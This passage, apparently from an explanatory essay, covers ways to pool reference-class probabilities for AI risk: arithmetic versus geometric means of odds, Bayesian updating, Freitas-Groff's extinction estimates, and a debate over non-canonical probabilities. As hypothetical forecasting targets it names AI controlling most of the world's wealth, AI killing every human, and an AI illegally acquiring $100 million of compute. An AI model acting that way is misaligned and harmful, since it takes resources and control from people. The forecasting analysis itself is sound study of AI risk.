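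Adjusting the estimate is harder than the restaurant example suggests. Muehlhauser's example is processor speeds, which had risen for decades. An outside view suggested that they would keep rising, while an inside view based on energy use and heat suggested trouble around 2005. The trend broke in 2004. A commenter suspected hindsight, so a researcher checked the chip industry's published roadmaps. The researcher found warnings that speeds might stall between 2003 and 2005, but nobody who had predicted that they would. Roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 still included target speeds that proved far too high. The engineers understood the problem but didn't know whether someone would solve it, so they could not have been sure which way to adjust.

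### Two ways to average

Pooling means combining several probabilities for the same proposition into one. Take the proposition that by 2070 AI systems will control more of the world's wealth than people do. Suppose, for illustration, that religious prophecies suggest a probability of 0.5%, technology forecasts 10%, expert warnings 40% and measured trends 60%.

The simplest method is the weighted arithmetic mean. If p₁ to pₙ are the estimates and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1, the pooled probability is

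p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The other common method is the weighted geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability to odds, o = p/(1 − p), raises the odds to the power of their weight and multiplies the results:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and then p = o/(1 + o).

In the example, the odds are 0.005, 0.111, 0.667 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.00056. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the fourth root of that product, 0.154, which is a probability of 13.3%. The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities is about twice as high.

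| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on each class | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| 70% on prophecies, 10% on each other class | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| 70% on trends, 10% on each other class | 47.1% | 37.6% |

The geometric mean is much more sensitive to very small probabilities than the arithmetic mean. If the prophecies suggested 0.005% instead of 0.5%, the equally weighted arithmetic mean would fall only from 27.6% to 27.5%, while the geometric mean would fall from 13.3% to 4.6%. This gives both sides a way to cheat. A believer who uses the arithmetic mean can guarantee a result of at least 6% by adding a class with a rate of 60% and giving it a weight of only 10%. A sceptic who uses the geometric mean can lower the result as far as they like by adding a class with a rate close enough to zero.

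#### Choosing between the methods

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the estimates is right and nobody knows which. Suppose one engineer says a footbridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a crowd, another says one in a billion, and one of them must have misread the drawings. The chance of a collapse is then about 25%. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 1 in 32,000.

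*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. In its example, one expert gives a claim a 10% probability, another gives it 1%, and the person hearing them has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent when there are more than two outcomes. Here are two invented forecasts of how AI will turn out:

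| Outcome | First forecast | Second forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 40% | 20.5% | 7.6% |
| People survive without power | 9% | 40% | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| People stay in control | 90% | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The geometric results add up to 88%, although one of the outcomes has to happen. A forecaster can rescale them to total 100%, but the extinction estimate then depends on how finely the forecaster divides the other outcomes.

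In two large evaluations of real forecasts, the geometric mean outperformed both the arithmetic mean and the median. Those evaluations pooled the judgments of people who had each considered the whole question, whereas a reference class covers only part of the evidence. The record of failed prophecies, for example, leaves out what is happening in AI laboratories.

The story of the two engineers also doesn't fit reference classes well, because there is no reason to think that one class is right and the others are wrong. Muehlhauser deliberately wrote of model "combination" rather than "averaging" for a related reason. He cites a 2011 machine-learning paper in which Monteith and colleagues found that the standard Bayesian way to average models does worse than expected in practice because it assumes that exactly one model is correct. Allowing mixtures of models gave better results. But they could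 test mixtures against known answers, which nobody can do for the long-run effects of AI, so it is safer to calculate both means and report how far apart they are.

### Updating the pooled estimate

The pooled figure is a prior, so specific evidence about AI can still change it. Suppose AI systems begin to manage large investment funds without human approval, and this is five times as likely if the proposition about wealth is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 5 raises a prior of 13.3% to about 43%, and a prior of 1.9% to about 9%. Two people who used the same four classes, method and evidence would still differ by a factor of nearly five because they started with different weights.

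With the geometric mean, the order of updating and pooling doesn't matter. Updating all four class estimates and then pooling them with equal weights also gives 43%. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 27.6% gives 65.6%, but updating each class first and then averaging gives 50.8%. The second calculation keeps the weights equal, when they should shift toward the classes that made the evidence more probable.

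The forecaster should not count the same evidence twice. If they arrived at 60% for the trends partly because AI systems had started managing funds, the prior already includes some of that evidence. Dividing the odds for trends by 5 removes it and lowers that estimate from 60% to 23%. The pooled prior then falls from 13.3% to 9.3%, and applying the evidence once brings it to 34% instead of 43%.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice with AI because measured trends consist of recent progress. Someone who extends METR's time horizons to get a class estimate, and then updates on how impressive the latest models are, has probably counted those models twice. The remedy is to choose a cut-off date, use only earlier data for the classes, and treat everything later as new evidence.

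### Freitas-Groff's pooled estimate

The most thorough attempt to pool reference classes for AI is the 2023 study by Freitas-Groff. He describes it as rough and not academic, and asks readers not to take it as the last word. He used five classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years:

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
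|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Existing AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | 1 in 5 billion | 59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| All classes, with his weights | – | – | 3.75% | 0.032% |

#### How he measured each class

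For the arrival of intelligent species, he began with humans. Half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after people reached their part of the world, as did 67% of megafauna genera, the groups into which biologists sort related species. But humans may be an exception among intelligent animals, since he knew of no other ape that had caused extinctions. He therefore also divided the human figures by the number of great apes or of all primates:

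| Who counts as a newly intelligent species | Share of megafauna species driven extinct by each |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| The eight species of great ape | 6.25% |
| About 450 species of primate | 0.11% |

The class also includes forecasts of mammal extinctions over the next century and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. Each new mammal predator on an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals had no effect.

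He then had to decide how fast AI would act. People wiped out hardly any species in their first fifty years, which suggests a risk near zero if AI moves at the same speed. But AI might do as much computation in fifty years as all humans had done by the time the large animals died out. He weighted the two assumptions equally.

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Most estimates of their risk come from physics or past data. The highest estimate is for biological terrorism and assumes that deaths follow a power law, in which larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate.

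For existing AI systems, he extrapolated from the death tolls in a database of AI accidents to an accident that kills eight billion people. He had at most a few dozen fatal accidents to work with, and none of the curves he tried passed a test of fit. He thinks this class provides very little evidence about extinction. The row's mean is also higher than its highest estimate, which must be a mistake. The 0.10% appears to be the figure for ten years, and fifty years at the same rate would give about 0.52%.

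The range for product defects is wide because he used several definitions of a serious defect. The high end, 59%, is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and the low end is a rough estimate of the chance of dying from recalled meat. He considers the product-defect class only slightly more informative than the one for existing AI.

#### Counting inventions singly or by category

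For threatening inventions, he searched a timeline of inventions for any that could have seemed capable of causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. None had, so he used the Jeffreys version of the rule of succession. His results imply that he found 81 such inventions, which belonged to nine separate categories:

| What counts as one trial | Trials | Estimated chance of extinction | Highest rate that passes his 1% check |
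|---|---|---|---|
| Each invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Each category of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |

The history is the same in both rows, but the second estimate is eight times the first. If a new kind of bomb shares most of its dangers with the previous one, counting by category makes more sense. If each new bomb was a fresh chance for something to go wrong, so does counting them singly. (A third count, based on the share of emerging technologies that people have called an extinction risk, gives the 6.3% in the earlier table.)

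#### Zeros, weights and the final range

A single estimate of zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are. Freitas-Groff avoids this by winsorising, which means replacing the most extreme values with the next most extreme. But the replacement is arbitrary, and tiny estimates cause almost the same problem as zeros. His list of known threats includes a yearly chance of 1 in 10^660 that the vacuum of space collapses. Giving that figure a weight of 1% in a geometric mean would divide the pooled odds by about four million.

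He started from equal weights, reduced them where two estimates were largely redundant, and departed from them when he thought a class was especially relevant. He gave the most weight to the intelligent species, then to the known threats, and far less to the rest. Equal weights on the five classes would give an arithmetic mean of about 2.6% and a geometric mean of about 0.09%. His weights raise the arithmetic mean to 3.75% and lower the geometric mean to 0.032%, because the two classes he weighted most have estimates at opposite extremes. The choice of mean affects the result more than his weights do, since under those weights the arithmetic mean is more than 100 times the geometric mean.

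His overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which he states without deriving. The upper limit is close to the 16.8% he gets by dividing the 67% of megafauna genera that went extinct by the four genera of great apes. The lower limit falls between the mean and the maximum for known threats. So the upper limit comes mainly from what humans did to other animals, and the lower from how hard it seems to be for natural disasters, wars and diseases to kill every human. Only the megafauna class, without the adjustment for other apes, would support a probability of extinction above one half.

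He was surprised to get a much higher range, 5% to 60%, for the share of human resources that AI might control. Part of his explanation is that people and their organisations have already taken over much of the world, so this outcome has precedents that human extinction lacks.

He calls his headline result the chance of extinction by 2070, but his tables estimate the risk in the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. The two are equal only if it arrives almost at once. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives by 2070 should halve his figures, then reduce them further because a later arrival leaves less time for a catastrophe before 2070.

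### Problems that remain after pooling

The most obvious objection is that people who disagreed about the class will now disagree about the weights. In the example about wealth, someone who trusted only prophecies would say 0.5% and someone who trusted only trends would say 60%, 120 times as much. If each gives their favourite class 70% of the weight, the ratio shrinks to about 20 with the geometric mean and about 4 with the arithmetic mean. Pooling narrows the dispute because each side has to give the other's class some weight, though that weight can be small.

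The rules for rejecting a class can also help with weights, for instance by requiring people to set the weights before they know the rates. This is difficult in practice. When a reader suggested that Freitas-Groff use the fate of other human species as a class, he found that *Homo sapiens* might have wiped out one of about 18, or 6%. He considered this too uncertain to include, but he gave his results for other animals more weight because they were similar. Agreement between two sets of cases can be a good reason to trust both, but here both sets mostly reflect the behaviour of our own species.

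#### Overlapping classes

Classes that share cases or causes give less information than the same number of independent classes. Suppose a sceptic splits the prophecies into Christian and other prophecies, each with an estimate of 0.5%, and gives all five classes equal weight. The geometric mean falls from 13.3% to 7.2% with no new evidence. A believer could raise it by splitting the trends into hardware and software. The right response is to give redundant classes less weight, as Freitas-Groff does, but this requires judging how much they overlap.

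Multicalibration handles overlap between classes better than averaging does. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* describes this method, which comes from research on fairness in algorithms and makes a single model consistent with the records of many classes at once. For the driver with the small hatchback, the model would have to predict a 9% accident rate on average for drivers under 25 and a 3% rate on average for owners of her car. Its prediction for her could differ from both averages. But two models can meet all such requirements and still make very different predictions for the same person, so the method can't settle an individual case such as the claim about AI.

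#### Different questions

An average makes sense only if every number in it estimates the same quantity. The share of animal species that humans wiped out is the chance that a species dies out, given that a more intelligent one has arrived. The share of car models that manufacturers recall is the chance of a fault that seldom kills anyone. Freitas-Groff treats both as estimates of the chance of human extinction. For control of resources, he pools the share of land that people use with the probability that a major invention transforms society, and he admits that these are quite different.

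Some classes estimate successive steps, so their probabilities should be multiplied. The prophecies and conquests, for example, gave estimates of 5% and 50%, which together make a 2.5% chance of disaster. Averaging them would give 27.5%, which isn't the probability of either step. Pooling works better for estimates of the same step, such as several estimates of when the technology will arrive.

#### Weak classes and extreme results

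Adding more classes doesn't help if they are all bad. *Multitudinous outside views* objects to people using a class that works poorly just because they can't find a better one, as if calling it a "reference class" were an argument that the prediction is correct. Weighting several classes takes some inside view, as choosing one does, but starting with recorded frequencies still helps because other people can check them.

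Errors also matter more when someone compares many risks and picks out the largest. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the "optimizer's curse" to such rankings. When estimates contain random errors, the highest one is probably there partly because its error was upward, and the most uncertain estimates are the most likely to reach the top.

Suppose ten hazards each carry a true risk of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The highest estimate will then be 10% in all but about one case in a thousand. A sceptic who quotes the lowest estimate will almost always quote 0.1%. The same thing can happen within one pool if someone tries several weights and methods and reports the most striking result.

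### When rival frameworks fit the same evidence

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that averaging can't fix estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical because people agree on the physics and new observations keep narrowing the estimate, but people disagree about what would cause or prevent an AI catastrophe, so its probability is not canonical.

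The essay illustrates this with two thinkers, without claiming to represent their full views. Nick Bostrom has compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an asteroid that people welcome because they think it will make them immortal. Someone who starts from the asteroid finds it simple to describe how AI kills everyone and complicated to describe how institutions keep it safe, while the reverse may be true for someone who starts from the surgery.

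This matters because many theories of reasoning give simpler hypotheses a higher prior. In the version that the essay uses, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis (one binary digit) halves its probability. Suppose that one group of hypotheses implies an 80% chance of catastrophe and another implies 1%. If a framework describes the dangerous group in five fewer bits, it makes that group 32 times as probable as the other. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

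(32/33) × 80% + (1/33) × 1% = 77.6%.

A framework that describes the safe group in five fewer bits reverses the weights and gives 3.4%. Averaging over both groups of hypotheses within each framework does not bring the two figures together. Pooling the frameworks with equal weights gives 40.5% with the arithmetic mean and 25.9% with the geometric mean, but no evidence supports weighting them equally.

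The essay argues that new evidence can't narrow the gap as it normally would, because both frameworks predict everything that has happened so far equally well. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and each person keeps their prior. New events may even widen the gap. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while the other expects the scare to lead to regulation in time.

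A person can translate any hypothesis from one framework into the other, and the length of the translation limits how far the two priors can differ. If the translation is long, they can still differ widely.

#### The objection about a meteor

One commenter imagined intelligent aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor. If they saw one the size of the Moon heading towards them, they could still use physics to predict the result. The commenter thought AI was similar, because arguments about it rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and the world already contains plenty of evidence about all of these. An ideal reasoner could use that evidence to settle the argument.

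The essay's author replied that the aliens agree on how meteors work, while people who argue about AI disagree on the mechanism. A lot of evidence doesn't help unless the two sides expected different things.

The reply is correct if the frameworks predict the same history, but the essay assumes this more than it shows it. People with different views of AI have made different forecasts, and in the 2022 tournament the experts gave the later mathematics results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. But that was evidence about the pace of progress, not about catastrophe, where the essay's argument is stronger.

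The essay goes too far when it claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. Someone who expects a 1% chance of catastrophe every year would give a thousand safe years a probability of only about 1 in 23,000, so those years would count heavily against their view. The essay's claim holds only for someone who expects no danger until AI passes some threshold it hasn't yet reached. Many people who worry about AI hold a view like that.

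#### Defining a permanent loss

The essay's second argument concerns the event itself. Many writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite observation can confirm that a loss is permanent, because people might recover the year after it ends. The essay proves that any practical test for such an event must misjudge some possible futures, and that reducing the errors requires information no computation can supply. Two people may therefore be estimating the probability of slightly different events.

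This is a problem for the word "permanently" in an epochal claim, but not for claims with a date and a clear test. For example, "By 2070, AI will have killed every human being" will be either true or false in 2070. The second argument is therefore a reason to state the claim more precisely, while the first applies even to a precisely stated claim.

#### Agreeing on warning signs

The essay's solution is for the two sides to agree in advance on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on which way that event should change their estimates. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own.

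Suppose that people who find the dangerous hypotheses natural give this a 60% chance of happening by 2030, while the others give it 5%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 12 in favour of the first group. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, which favours the second group. Either result would be informative, unlike another year without a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would serve the same purpose in their study of sceptics and concerned experts, but the best one closed only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

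### Reporting a range

Instead of a single number, a forecaster can report a range. For the proposition about wealth, there are several to choose from:

| What the forecaster reports | Result |
|---|---|
| One pooled number (geometric mean, equal weights) | 13.3% |
| Geometric means under the three sets of weights | 1.9–37.6% |
| Arithmetic means under the three sets of weights | 11.4–47.1% |
| Lowest and highest single class | 0.5–60% |

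The last range needs no weights, but the classes with the lowest and highest estimates determine it, and adding classes can only widen it. The ranges in the middle rows are narrower because every class has some influence, but they still depend on which weights the forecaster considered reasonable.

Whether the width matters depends on the decision. There is no need to argue about weights if a precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, because all the pooled estimates are higher than that, or if it is worthwhile only above 60%, because none of them are. At a threshold of 20%, the answer depends on the weights and the method, so they are worth arguing about. Bostrom's paper on the timing of superhuman AI similarly avoids choosing a number. He works out the best course of action for chances of catastrophe from 1% to 99%, and leaves readers to apply their own.

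Some decisions require a single number. An insurer covering a £1 million loss can't quote a premium of between £19,000 and £376,000. Even then, publishing the class estimates and weights alongside the pooled figure lets a reader who would give prophecies less weight, or trends more, recalculate it.
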